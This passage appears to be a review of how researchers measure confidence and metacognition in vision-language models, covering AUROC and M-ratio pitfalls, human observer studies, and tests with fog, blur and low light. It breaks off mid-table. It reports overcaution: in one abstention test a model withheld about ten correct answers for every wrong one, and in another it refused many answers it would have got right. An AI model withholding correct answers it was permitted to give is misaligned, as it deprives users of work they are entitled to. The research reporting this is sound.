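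A model that uses few confidence levels produces a coarse ROC curve, because each extra level adds only one point. For example, an ideal observer with a d' of 2 has a type-2 AUROC of about 0.80. If this observer can only say "confident" or "not confident", and says "confident" on 82% of right answers and 42% of wrong ones, the curve has a single point between its two ends. Joining the three points with straight lines gives an area of 0.70. The area is smaller because the two-level scale records less of the observer's evidence, although the evidence itself is as good as before.

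*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports an extreme case. Before training, Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, gave near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its replies to trivia questions, and its type-2 AUROC was 0.55. After training, it gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It gave 95% to about 78% of its right answers and 23% of its wrong ones, and its new AUROC of 0.77 comes entirely from those two rates.

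Calibration error suffers too, since most of its bins are empty or nearly so.

Changing the range of the confidence scale doesn't stop models from favoring certain numbers. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models' ratings clustered even closer to the top. On a scale from 3 to 38, the models still favored multiples of five, and Qwen3-30B gave ratings clearly outside the permitted range in 21% of replies. A scale from 0 to 20 raised every model's M-ratio (from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2). But Dai and Wang also calculated d' from the table of confidence against correctness, so the gain is weak evidence for that scale.

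A better precaution is to publish how often the model used each rating. Anyone comparing stated confidence with answer probability should also sort the probabilities into the same number of levels, with about the same share of answers in each. Otherwise answer probability may score higher only because it can take more values.

### The M-ratio still depends on d'

Researchers divide meta-d' by d' to remove the effect of how well the observer sees, but this removes only most of the effect. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures on six large datasets from people doing two-choice visual tasks.

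Rahnev first checked that the measures fall when confidence tracks accuracy less closely, as any valid measure should. The test lowered confidence by one point on a few correct answers and raised it by one point on a few wrong ones, and all 17 measures fell. In one dataset, altering just 2% of trials cut the average meta-d' from 1.14 to 0.98, so even a few bad ratings can noticeably lower a score.

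The next test was whether scores change when only the difficulty of the display or the general level of confidence changes. Rahnev gives the changes in standard deviations:

| Measure | Easier displays | Higher confidence overall |
|---|---|---|
| Type-2 AUROC | +2.29 | +0.51 |
| meta-d' | +2.47 | +0.44 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | +0.27 |
| meta-d' minus d' | −0.58 | +0.43 |

The M-ratio is far steadier than AUROC when difficulty changes, but it overcorrects slightly, so the same person scores a little lower on easier displays. It also rises somewhat when a person uses the upper end of the confidence scale more, which matters for models because many of them rarely use the rest of the scale. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, also found that the M-ratio depends only weakly on d', much less than the plain difference does.

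A small d' is a more serious problem because it makes the M-ratio unstable. If the true d' and meta-d' are both 0.3 and each estimate may be off by 0.15, the M-ratio could come out anywhere from 0.33 to 3. If both true values were 2, the same errors would keep it between 0.86 and 1.16. Rahnev advises aiming for a d' above 1, or about 69% accuracy. An M-ratio from images in thick fog, where a model is close to guessing, is therefore very unreliable.

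People's M-ratios also varied from day to day. With 400 trials per day, the agreement between days was 0.42 out of 1 for M-ratio, compared with 0.84 for d'. A model with fixed weights doesn't change from day to day, so this figure may not apply to models.

Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as the default because no other measure clearly beat it, but advises adding a second measure with different weaknesses, such as meta-noise. Meta-noise estimates how much noise enters between the answer and the confidence rating, and overall confidence affects it in the opposite direction from the M-ratio. If one model scores better than another on both measures, overall confidence is unlikely to explain the result.

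### Is there a dog in the picture?

The standard theory assumes equally wide bell curves, which is reasonable for two patches side by side but doubtful for questions about whether something is present. Pictures without a dog all provide roughly no evidence of one. In pictures with a dog, it may fill the frame or only its tail may show behind a sofa, so the evidence varies more.

The effect on confidence can be large. Say the evidence averages 0 when there is no dog and 2 when there is one, and the observer answers "absent" whenever it is below 1. The observer feels sure of "absent" if the evidence is below −1:

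| | Sure of "absent" when there is no dog | Sure of "absent" when there is a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Equally wide curves | 19% | 1% |
| "Dog" curve twice as wide | 19% | 22% |

These are shares of the "absent" answers in each case. With equal curves, the observer is hardly ever sure when it has missed a dog. With the wide curve, it is sure slightly more often when it has missed a dog than when there was none. In both cases it rates its confidence by the distance from the criterion, and only the spread of the pictures has changed.

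In *An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance*, Kellij, Fahrenfort and colleagues (2020) found a milder version of this in people. They asked 35 students whether briefly shown pictures contained an animal. In some trials they scrambled the picture, and in others they showed it so soon after an earlier target that people often failed to notice it. Accuracy was about 70% in both conditions. Confidence in "present" answers was equally informative in both, but confidence in "absent" answers was less informative for scrambled pictures. Simulations with unequal curves reproduced this difference.

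The meta-d' fit goes wrong for the same reason. If the assumed widths are wrong, the fit compares the real observer with the wrong ideal observer.

Researchers can check whether the two curves are equally wide by plotting the z-score of the hit rate against the z-score of the false-alarm rate at each confidence threshold. If they are, the points fall on a straight line with a slope of 1. The safest remedy is to ask the model which of two pictures contains the dog. If the question has to be whether the dog is present, researchers should at least report "present" and "absent" answers separately.

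### Easy and hard images in one pile

Most image benchmarks mix easy pictures with hard ones. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) uses an extreme case to show why this mixing inflates the estimates. Half the displays are blank, so the observer guesses and gets 50% right. The other half are perfectly clear, and the observer gets them all right. Total accuracy is 75%, as it could be on an ordinary task of medium difficulty.

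Now suppose the observer says "not confident" for every blank display and "confident" for every clear one. Out of 200 trials, it gets 150 right and is confident in 100 of those, but in none of its 50 errors. Its type-2 AUROC is 0.83, higher than the 0.80 that an ideal observer with a d' of 2 can reach on displays of equal difficulty. But this observer can't tell which of its guesses were wrong. Its ratings depend only on the display, so someone who had never seen its answers could have given the same ones.

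Rahnev and Fleming then measured the inflation in real data from 31 people. The original experiment had kept adjusting the contrast to hold accuracy at about 71%, so each person saw a range of contrasts. Pooling all the trials raised the type-2 AUROC by 0.034 and the M-ratio by 0.18 compared with using trials at a single contrast, with no significant change in d'. People who had seen a wider range of contrasts showed more inflation. The M-ratio doesn't correct for this, because d' summarises the whole mixture and doesn't capture differences in difficulty between displays. Photographs vary far more than these patches did, so the inflation in an image benchmark could well be larger.

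The remedy is to calculate the measure within each level of difficulty and average the results. This is easy when researchers control the contrast or the fog. They can match ordinary photographs for difficulty only roughly, perhaps by object size or by how often people answer the question correctly.

Splitting the data by difficulty can change the conclusion. The trained Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.77 over all questions, but when Cacioli sorted them into easy, medium and hard groups, training had not reliably improved the ranking of answers within any group. This was a severe test because the groups were based on how often the model itself had answered correctly in ten attempts, which left few errors among the easy questions and few correct answers among the hard ones.

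A pooled AUROC is useful for deciding which answers to double-check, since a model's lower confidence on foggy pictures helps with that whatever its cause. It misleads only when we take it as evidence that the model monitors its own answers, beyond noticing which pictures would be hard for any model.

### Which measure suits which task

Calibration aside, the choice of measure depends on the task:

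| Task | Example | Usable measures | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-choice, both options shown | Which patch has the higher contrast? | M-ratio, reported with d'; type-2 AUROC if accuracy is matched | d' above 1, one level of difficulty, several ratings in real use |
| Two-choice, present or absent | Is there a dog in the picture? | Type-2 AUROC for each answer separately; M-ratio only if the curves are about equally wide | Slope of the z plot |
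| Multiple-choice | Which of these four objects is in the box? | Type-2 AUROC; information-based efficiency | Results within each level of difficulty, spread of ratings |
| Open answer | What is the man holding? | Type-2 AUROC; information-based efficiency | The same, plus human checks of rejected answers for every model |

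## What happens when models are tested like human observers?

Psychologists have tested people on two-choice tasks with simple displays for decades, so we can compare models with a human standard. In most conditions, people are good at judging how reliable their perception of a glimpse is. The pattern of their mistakes gives clues to how they make these judgments.

### Betting on a glimpse

Many researchers believe that people can identify a faint image while feeling that they are only guessing. Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, tested this on nine people. Each trial had two showings, both with bursts of visual noise. In one showing, a striped patch appeared between the bursts for less than a twentieth of a second, and the noise made it hard to see. The other showing had no patch. People had to say whether the stripes tilted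 left or right in both showings, so their answer about the one without a patch was always a guess. They also bet on whichever of their two answers they felt surer of.

Because people only compare their two answers, the bets don't depend on how readily each person says "confident".

Someone who saw the patch without knowing it would get the tilt right more than half the time but bet at random. Peters and Lau found no sign of this. As soon as people did better than chance on the tilt, they did better than chance on the bets.

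People's bets still looked slightly worse than their answers. When they got 75% of the tilts right, they bet on the real patch only 69% of the time. But a simulated ideal observer had a similar shortfall, because only the noise in one showing can spoil the tilt answer, while noise in either showing can spoil the bet by making the blank look more convincing.

It is harder to say whether people are exactly ideal. On average, the ideal observer explained 56.5% of the variation in people's choices, and a version with noise added to its bets explained 53.9%. That difference is statistically significant but small, so it is safer to say that people are close to ideal.

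### Noise the observer doesn't know about

Peters, Fesi and colleagues (2017), in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation to visual cortex induces suboptimal introspection*, disrupted brain activity instead of altering the picture. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation, which sends a magnetic pulse through the skull and briefly disrupts the area beneath. In each trial, fourteen people judged the tilt of two bars and said which bar was more visible. One of the bars was shown with a pulse to the visual cortex, which lowered sensitivity (d') by 1.1 on average.

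People who knew about this loss should have found the pulsed showing less visible. When both showings were blank, the researchers' model of such an observer picked the pulsed one 43% of the time, while their model of an observer unaware of the added noise picked it 58% of the time. The real people picked it 61% of the time.

It may seem odd that noise could make something look clearer. Suppose the evidence averages 1 in favour of the right answer, and the noise normally has a standard deviation of 1. Doubling the noise has these effects:

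| | Normal noise | Doubled noise |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 84% | 69% |
| Trials with strong evidence (2 or more, for either answer) | 16% | 38% |
| Chance of being right when the evidence is exactly 2 | 98% | 73% |

An observer used to the normal noise treats evidence of 2 as near certainty. When the noise doubles, the observer makes more errors and feels nearly certain more often.

Some of the data don't clearly show unawareness. The 61% was only just significantly above 50%. When both showings had a bar and people did equally well on each, they picked the pulsed one 52% of the time, which lies between the two predictions and doesn't differ significantly from either. Still, the unaware observer fitted the data as a whole better. When Peters and colleagues let the model observer take account of any fraction of the added noise, the best-fitting fraction was 4%.

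### Confidence without accuracy

In *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, Rahnev (2026) counts well over 50 studies from the last 15 years in which one condition made people more confident than another without making them more accurate. Brain stimulation is one of six ways to produce this effect.

The most common way to change people's confidence without changing their accuracy is to strengthen the evidence for both answers at once. In one of Rahnev's examples, people see left-tilted stripes laid over right-tilted ones and say which set has the higher contrast. If the contrast of both sets increases but the task stays equally hard, people become more confident.

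Things other than the image can also affect confidence. After an easy trial, people are more confident on the next one, even if it is a different task. People who are told during training that they are doing better than others are later more confident but no more accurate.

Some of these findings conflict. In a task with red and blue patches, stronger and more varied colours made people *less* confident, and studies of attention and peripheral vision have found effects in both directions.

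No single explanation covers every case. Unnoticed noise, as in the magnetic stimulation study, explains some cases better than the popular idea that people consider only the evidence for the answer they chose. Rahnev tests that idea on a task where people choose the circle with more dots. When the choice changes from 100 against 80 dots to 100 against 99, simulated accuracy drops from 83% to 52%. Observers who considered only the circle they chose would report high confidence *more* often, on 43% of trials instead of 27%, but real people become less confident.

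### The faintest pattern a model can detect

Knowing what a model can see helps in testing how well it judges its own vision. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) measured the contrast sensitivity of eight open VLMs of 2 to 8 billion parameters in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They made patches of noise in which light and dark alternated at a chosen fineness, showed them to the models at 160 levels of contrast, and asked whether the image contained a pattern. A model's threshold is the contrast at which it answers "yes" half the time. Its sensitivity is 1 divided by the threshold, so a threshold of 0.02 gives a sensitivity of 50.

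People are most sensitive to patterns with 4 to 6 cycles of light and dark per degree of vision, where a degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length. The models tended to be less sensitive than people to coarse patterns, and some were more sensitive to fine ones. The correlation between a model's sensitivity curve and the human one ranged from 0.31 for Qwen2.5-VL 7B to 0.86 for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL 3B. No model matched both the shape and the height of the human curve.

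The wording of the question also mattered. The researchers tried 25 versions, for instance replacing "pattern" with "texture" or "visible" with "discernible". The InternVL2.5 models often changed their answers about the same image, while LLaVA-1.5 7B was fairly steady.

The thresholds are also hard to interpret, because a model that answers "yes" more readily gets a lower threshold even if its perception is no better. Showing the model both options and asking it to choose, such as which patch has the higher contrast, reduces this problem.

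### Contrast, size and shape

Kumaran and colleagues, in their July 2026 study, used questions of this kind. They tested three open models that answered directly (Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B) and one that reasons before answering, Google's Gemini Flash 3. There were three simple tasks:

- **Contrast:** which of two patches of noise, left or right, has the higher contrast?
- **Size:** which of two circles, one above the other, is larger?
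- **Shape:** is a square with rounded corners more angular or more round?

In the shape task, no outside standard fixes where "angular" ends and "round" begins, so the researchers drew the line where each model tended to switch between the two answers. This point was 73% of the way from square to circle for Qwen and 38% for Gemma 3. An "error" on this task is therefore an answer that doesn't match the model's own usual boundary.

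To measure confidence, the researchers compared the two answers' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The model's answer is the one with the higher logit, and the size of the gap between the two serves as the model's confidence. A gap of 0 means the answers are equally probable, and a gap of 2.2 means one is nine times as probable as the other.

A VLM computes the same logits every time it receives the same image, so Kumaran and colleagues varied irrelevant details of the images to stand in for the noise in human perception. They drew new random noise for each patch in the contrast task and moved each circle by up to 6 pixels in the size task.

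These details change the model's internal evidence a little, so some images favour the right answer more than others of the same strength. Experiments on people and animals similarly use clouds of moving dots, with new dots each time but the same share moving together.

### Four signatures

If the gap reflects noisy evidence in the way the theory describes, four things should be true:

1. The more strongly the image favours an answer, the more often the model gives it.
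2. The gap moves steadily from favouring one answer to favouring the other as the evidence in the image does.
3. Among images with equally strong evidence, answers with a larger gap are right more often.
4. As the evidence gets stronger, the gap grows on right answers and shrinks on wrong ones.

The first two show only that the image drives the answer, and a crude score could pass them. The fourth is the strictest and also the least obvious. Here is what the standard theory predicts if the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and confidence is the distance of the evidence from the criterion:

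| Strength of evidence | Right answers | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

An error on an easy image requires a lot of noise in the wrong direction. The noise is rarely much larger than it needs to be, so the evidence usually ends up just past the criterion and confidence is low. On a graph, confidence in correct answers and confidence in errors start at the same point and spread apart like half of an X as the images get easier, so researchers call this the folded-X pattern.

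A signal that only reflected how easy an image looks would instead rise on easy images whether the answer was right or wrong.

People don't always show the folded X, though. Rahnev describes experiments in which easier displays made people more confident in their errors too. The pattern is good evidence that confidence follows the evidence behind each answer, but its absence doesn't prove otherwise.

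### Results from four models

Qwen showed all four signatures on all three tasks. On the contrast task, the gap predicted whether an answer was correct with a type-2 AUROC of 0.907. The true difference in contrast, which the model doesn't receive as a number, had an AUROC of 0.864, and the two combined reached 0.926.

Some of that 0.907 comes from mixing easy and hard images, so the researchers sorted the images by difficulty into four bands. Within these bands, Qwen's answers with larger gaps were still right more often on every task. Difficulty still varies somewhat within each band, but the gap also improved predictions when the calculation already included the exact difference in contrast.

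For the fourth signature, the other models mostly agreed with Qwen:

| Model | Contrast | Size | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | fell | fell | fell |
| Gemma 3 12B | flat | fell | fell |
| Gemma 4 12B | fell | excluded | fell |
| Gemini Flash 3 | fell | not tested | not tested |

Each entry gives the change in confidence on wrong answers as the evidence got stronger. The one exception is Gemma 3 on contrast, where confidence on wrong answers stayed level, although the model was still right more often when the gap was larger. The researchers excluded Gemma 4's size results because it was right only 51% of the time, largely due to a strong bias towards one answer.

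Gemini needed a different procedure because a reasoning model's gap becomes extreme once it has written down its conclusion. The researchers cut off its reasoning at 90% of its length and then asked for the answer. Its accuracy was about the same as with the full reasoning.

The signatures describe how confidence changes with the evidence, and a model can show them even when its confidence has little practical use. Kumaran and colleagues also asked Qwen which of two cities has the larger population, which tests memory and involves no image. Qwen answered 61.8% of 50,000 questions correctly and produced the folded X, but its type-2 AUROC was only 0.59.

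A model's own confidence can also be a worse guide to its errors than an outsider's knowledge of how borderline each image is. For Gemma 4 on the shape task, a shape's distance from the model's boundary predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.908, compared with 0.815 for the gap between the model's answer probabilities.

### Blurred scenes

The researchers then blurred computer-drawn scenes of coloured blocks, balls and cylinders to varying degrees and asked Qwen and Gemini harder questions about them. The models had to judge either whether two groups had the same number of objects or whether a certain object was present.

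The gap still helped to predict which answers were right, beyond what the amount of blur revealed:

| Model and question | AUROC from blur alone | AUROC from blur and gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, equal numbers | 0.666 | 0.726 |
| Qwen, object present | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Gemini, equal numbers | 0.632 | 0.703 |
| Gemini, object present | 0.673 | 0.703 |

The folded-X pattern disappeared. As the scenes became clearer, confidence in right answers rose in all four cases. Confidence in wrong answers stayed roughly flat in three cases and rose in the fourth, Qwen on equal numbers.

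Kumaran and colleagues argue that this neither confirms nor refutes the theory. Unlike a difference in contrast, which favours one answer, blur only removes information. Nobody knows how a given amount of blur changes the model's internal evidence, so the theory makes no firm prediction about errors.

The table's results for Qwen are weaker evidence than they appear. The model had a strong tendency to say "yes", so the researchers analysed only questions where "yes" was correct. This meant that all its right answers were "yes" and all its wrong answers were "no", so the bias alone could explain larger gaps on right answers. Gemini had no such bias, and its results also include questions where "no" was correct.

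### Eight hundred right answers withheld

The researchers also tested whether Qwen acts on this useful signal by giving it the contrast task again. After each answer, they showed it the image and its own answer and let it either pass the answer on to the user or abstain. They told it to abstain unless it thought the answer had at least a 60% chance of being right, and that abstaining would disappoint the user.

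Qwen abstained on 87.7% of the images, although 92.2% of its original answers were right. The answers it passed on were 99.95% correct, and those it withheld were 91.2% correct. For every 1,000 images, this works out roughly as follows:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on | 123 | fewer than 1 |
| Withheld | 800 | 77 |

The model withheld nearly all of its wrong answers, but it also withheld ten right answers for every wrong one. In signal detection terms, its type-2 false-alarm rate (the share of wrong answers it gave) was about 0.1%, and its type-2 hit rate (the share of right answers it gave) was only 13%.

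The instruction called for far less caution than this. Among answers with less than a 60% chance of being right, more than 40% should be wrong. With about 77 errors per 1,000 images, there can be at most about 190 such answers. A model that judged its chances correctly and followed the instruction would have abstained on fewer than one image in five.

Qwen was much better at choosing which answers to withhold. The gap predicted its abstentions with an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.796 for the true difference in contrast. Adding the contrast difference to the gap raised the AUROC only to 0.843, so Qwen wasn't simply abstaining whenever the two patches were similar.

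Kumaran and colleagues call the policy near-optimal because it matched an ideal rule, which withholds the answers with the smallest gaps, on 91.6% of images. Two rules that each abstained on a random 87.7% of images would agree on 78% of them. Qwen did clearly better than that, but the comparison with the ideal rule measures only how well it ranked its answers, not whether an 87.7% abstention rate is a sensible response to a 60% threshold.

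The model may not have treated 60% as a probability. The researchers chose that wording by trial and error, because more permissive prompts made Qwen let nearly everything through and stricter ones made it withhold nearly everything. Anyone who wants a particular error rate from such a model would have to tune the prompt on images with known answers instead of relying on the number in the instruction.

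### Does the model allow for worse evidence?

All these results concern answer probability, and stated confidence could behave differently. For example, a model could show all four signatures in its logits and still state 90% confidence every time. Kumaran and colleagues cite related work in which answer probability and stated confidence influence a model's behaviour separately.

The experiments also don't show whether the models make the mistake that people made under magnetic stimulation. When evidence becomes less reliable, an observer should be less confident in the same reading. An observer who doesn't make this adjustment can still show all four signatures as long as the reliability stays the same, because among equally noisy images, stronger evidence means a better chance of being right whether or not the observer knows how noisy they are.

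To find out, researchers would have to vary the reliability of the evidence separately from its strength, for example by adding grain to both patches while keeping the difference in contrast the same. Suppose a gap of 2.2 corresponds to 90% accuracy on clean images. If accuracy at that gap is also 90% on grainy images, the model is allowing for the grain. If it drops to 70%, the model is treating poor evidence as if it were good. Kumaran and colleagues used a single scale of strength in each simple task, so their data can't distinguish these two cases.

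### The third lever

Animals can't rate their confidence in words, so psychologists let them skip hard questions instead. Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?* describes how David Smith, a psychologist at the University at Buffalo, trained a dolphin named Natua to choose one lever for a low sound and another for a high one. Smith rewarded each right answer with a fish. Some sounds were hard to tell apart, so he added a third lever that replaced the trial with an easier one, and Natua learned to use it.

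Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025), in *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, gave this kind of test to VLMs and to reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. The systems learned to tell apart two stimuli that were more similar on some trials than on others. They received a reward for a right choice and a penalty for a wrong one, and could decline to choose. A system whose uncertainty guides its decisions should decline more often when the stimuli are more alike.

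The researchers report "some limited evidence" that the systems monitored their uncertainty. Their conference abstract includes no model names or figures, so it adds little to the abstention test's results for Qwen.

The design also mixes easy and hard pairs, so a system could learn from the penalties to decline similar pairs without monitoring its own answers. Critics could say the same of a dolphin that avoids in-between sounds. Researchers can rule this out by requiring an answer on every trial, including those the system would decline, and checking whether, among equally similar pairs, the declined answers are wrong more often. Kumaran and colleagues collected Qwen's answer before offering it the chance to abstain. Among images of similar difficulty, Qwen was more likely to abstain when the gap was small.

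## Does stated confidence fall as images get worse?

Researchers can test this by asking a model the same question about the same photograph several times, degrading the image a little more each time. They then plot accuracy and average confidence against the amount of degradation. If confidence reflects what the model can see, both should fall together. On a question with four options, both should end near 25%.

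A model could pass this test just by detecting the fog and lowering its confidence in every answer, so failing it is a serious weakness.

### Fog measured in metres

Fauzan and Surya ran this test in October 2026 on five open models of 2 to 5 billion parameters. They used 1,000 photographs containing a vehicle or another outdoor object, so fog would be plausible. To save time, they gave Gemma 4 E2B only the first 600 and Qwen3-VL-4B only the first 400. They drew the red box after adding the fog, so the box stayed visible.

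Fog weakens the light from an object and mixes in a pale glow of its own. The share t of the object's light that gets through depends on its distance z and the visibility V:

t = e^(−3.912 × z / V)

Fauzan and Surya started with a visibility of 250 metres and halved it seven times, down to 1.95 metres. Visibility is the distance at which t, the share of light that gets through, falls to 2%. At 13.8 metres, the typical depth in these photographs, 81% of the light gets through when visibility is 250 metres, 42% at 62.5 metres, 3% at 15.6 metres and 0.1% at 7.8 metres. They also made a second set of images that imitated clear water, which absorbs red light about 28 times as fast as blue.

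The distances are estimates from another AI model, and their overall scale could be wrong. If every object were really twice as far away, every visibility figure would double, but the ratios between them would stay the same. The ratios are therefore more reliable than the values in metres.

At each level, the researchers recorded the answer, the answer probability, the stated confidence and, with a separate prompt, whether the model chose to abstain. Here are the results for Qwen3-VL-2B in fog:

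| Visibility | Accuracy | Answer probability | Stated confidence | Abstention ("too unclear") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 99% | 100% | 95% | 1% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 99% | 95% | 8% |
| 31.3 m | 92% | 97% | 94% | 18% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 91% | 93% | 44% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% |
| 3.9 m | 25% | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% |

Accuracy fell by 74 points and stated confidence by 5. The other models also dropped to about chance in the thickest fog, but their confidence varied more:

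| Model, at 1.95 m | Accuracy | Answer probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 25% | 81% | 90% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 24% | 68% | 93% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 29% | 79% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31% | 84% | 61% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 25% | 38% | no readable number |

### The blind spot

To measure how far confidence lags behind accuracy, Fauzan and Surya find the visibility at which each has lost half of what it can lose. They call the log ratio of the two the blind-spot width:

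W = log₁₀(V at which accuracy is half lost / V at which confidence is half lost)

"Half lost" means halfway between the value on clean photographs and chance. Qwen3-VL-2B starts at 99% accuracy, so its halfway mark is 62%, which it reaches when visibility is 12.4 metres. Its stated confidence starts at 95%, so the halfway mark for confidence is 60%. If confidence had reached 60% at 3.1 metres, where visibility is four times worse, W would be log₁₀(4), or 0.6. W is 0 when accuracy and confidence are half lost at the same visibility, and negative when confidence is half lost first.

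The model's confidence never came near 60%, so the sweep establishes only that any crossing lies beyond 1.95 metres. W is therefore at least 0.80, a factor of 6.3. Among the four models that were confident on clean photographs, the smallest such lower bound for answer probability in fog was a factor of 6.2.

These bounds depend on where the sweep stopped, and they probably understate the problem. Qwen3-VL-2B's stated confidence was still 90% when the image was a plain grey rectangle, so thicker fog would be unlikely to bring it down to the halfway mark.

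Qwen3-VL-4B is a partial exception. Its stated confidence fell from 95% to 61% in fog, one point short of its halfway mark, and crossed that mark under water. It still lagged well behind accuracy. At 7.8 metres, the model was right 41% of the time but stated 72% confidence. Its answer probability hardly changed, so stated confidence was the better warning of fog in this model. One model tested on 400 photographs is weak evidence that larger size explains the difference.

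SmolVLM2 is the other exception. It never gave a readable confidence number, but its answer probability fell from 70% to 38% as its accuracy fell from 85% to 25%, and each had completed half of its drop at nearly the same visibility. The model was underconfident on clear photographs.

### Could the test itself be at fault?

A model might name the right object without seeing it, for instance by choosing whichever option is most common in street photographs. In a pilot study with 200 images, models instead scored below chance on blank images, at 11% to 16%, because the wrong options seemed more plausible than the right one. Fauzan and Surya then chose the options so that each kind of object was about as likely to be a wrong option as the right answer. In the main study, the models scored 24% to 30% on a blank image and 25% to 29% when the question came with a different photograph, close to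 the 25% expected from guessing.

The request for a confidence rating might also have been badly worded, so the researchers tried two alternatives on 300 of the photographs. One asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The other told the model to give a low number if the image was too unclear to be sure. In the thickest fog, the average stated confidence was:

| Model | Accuracy | Original wording | "How likely" | "Give a low number" |
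|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 22% | 90% | 73% | 96% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 26% | 94% | 99% | 90% |

Asking "how likely" helped Qwen3-VL-2B somewhat: its confidence fell 26 points from its level on clean photographs, instead of 5. But the same wording made InternVL more confident, and directly instructing the models to give a low number left both at 90% or above.

Changing the question had a larger effect on InternVL. When the researchers asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the object in the box was a bus, InternVL's stated confidence fell from 94% on clean photographs to 40% in the thickest fog, although it had risen slightly on the naming task. The other three models that stated a number were about 100% confident in the same fog. Their high confidence is hard to judge because the models were by then answering "No" to nearly everything, which could just mean that no bus was visible.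 But InternVL's result shows that a model's stated confidence can fall on one task even if it stays flat on another.

### Offering a way out

Abstention tracked the fog much better than stated confidence did. When the abstention option read "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", the four models that were confident on clean photographs abstained more as the fog thickened. Their abstention rates reached the halfway mark slightly before they had lost half their accuracy, with W between −0.21 and −0.06.

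For Gemma and Qwen3-VL-4B, the option "I don't know" worked about as well as the longer option that spelled out the reason. InternVL started choosing it slightly late. Only Qwen3-VL-2B needed the reason spelled out. At 7.8 metres, it chose "I don't know" on 53% of questions, compared with 85% for the longer option. Under water, it never chose "I don't know" on more than 30% of questions, even when its accuracy was at chance.

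A good match between the average rates can hide many needless refusals. At 15.6 metres, Qwen3-VL-4B named 74% of the objects correctly when it had to choose, but it abstained on 64% of the questions when it was allowed to. Since 26% of its forced answers were wrong, it abstained on at least 38% of the questions even though its forced answer was right. The averages also can't show whether a model abstains because it can't make out the object or because the whole picture looks foggy.

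On the yes-or-no questions, the same four models chose the option at most 10% of the time at 7.8 metres. This may be because "No" was already a reasonable answer when nothing was visible.

### Glare, blur and darkness

In July 2026, Ferdous tested two small models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, on faults more typical of a phone camera. For each of 100 food photographs, the models chose the dish from four options. Ferdous applied JPEG compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilting, and shrinking followed by enlarging, each at three strengths. Including the clean photographs, there were 19 conditions and 3,800 answers.

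Qwen2-VL's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in every condition, and SmolVLM almost never stated a number. Stated confidence was therefore not a useful warning for either model.

Answer probability did much better. For Qwen2-VL, its type-2 AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.99 in every condition where the model made errors, except severe low light. The highest scores rest on very few errors, though. With mild JPEG compression, the model made one mistake in 100 answers, so the AUROC of 0.99 only means that the wrong answer had a lower probability than almost all the others. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 1 in the same condition.

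Severe glare is a better test because it caused 13 errors. There, answer probability scored 0.91 and stated confidence 0.69. SmolVLM's answer probability was less reliable. Its scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.96, and several were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

Both models did poorly in severe low light, which Ferdous simulated by cutting the brightness to 15% and adding noise. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but its stated confidence fell by only 3 points and its answer probability by 6. The AUROC for answer probability was 0.62 for Qwen2-VL and 0.54 for SmolVLM.

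Ferdous also tried to correct Qwen2-VL's stated confidence with a formula fitted to clean photographs. The model was right 99% of the time on those photographs, but its stated confidence was usually 90%, so the formula turned 90% into about 99%. This nearly eliminated the calibration error on clean photographs but increased it from 65 points to 76 in severe low light, because stated confidence there was still nearly 90% and the formula raised that too. Making stated confidence informative would require changing the model itself, such as by training it on noisy images.

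### A second look at the dark photographs

A companion study, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), casts some doubt on the collapse in low light. It used the same design and found that Qwen2-VL-2B was right 60% of the time in severe low light, compared with 22% in the first study. The companion study gave full credit to replies that named the right dish but ignored the requested format. If the first study marked such replies wrong, that could explain much of the difference, and it would also have made answer probability look worse.

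The companion study compared three versions of the model, two of them compressed by storing the weights in 4 bits each. These are averages over the 19 conditions:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 90% | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, compressed | 89% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, compressed | 94% | 0.69 | 0.98 |

Compression barely affected the small model's accuracy but made its answer probability much less reliable. The larger model always stated a readable confidence, but that number predicted its errors poorly. In severe low light, the larger model was right 80% of the time, and its answer probability had an AUROC of 0.89.

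### How far can answer probability be trusted?

Fauzan and Surya warn against relying on answer probability in fog, while Ferdous recommends it over stated confidence except in severe low light. They agree that stated confidence is unreliable. It hardly changes, so it neither falls with accuracy nor separates right answers from wrong ones.

Much of the disagreement about answer probability comes from how badly each study damaged the images. The AUROCs of the two uncompressed 2-billion-parameter Qwen models look quite consistent when we sort them by accuracy:

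| Model and condition | Accuracy | AUROC, answer probability |
|---|---|---|
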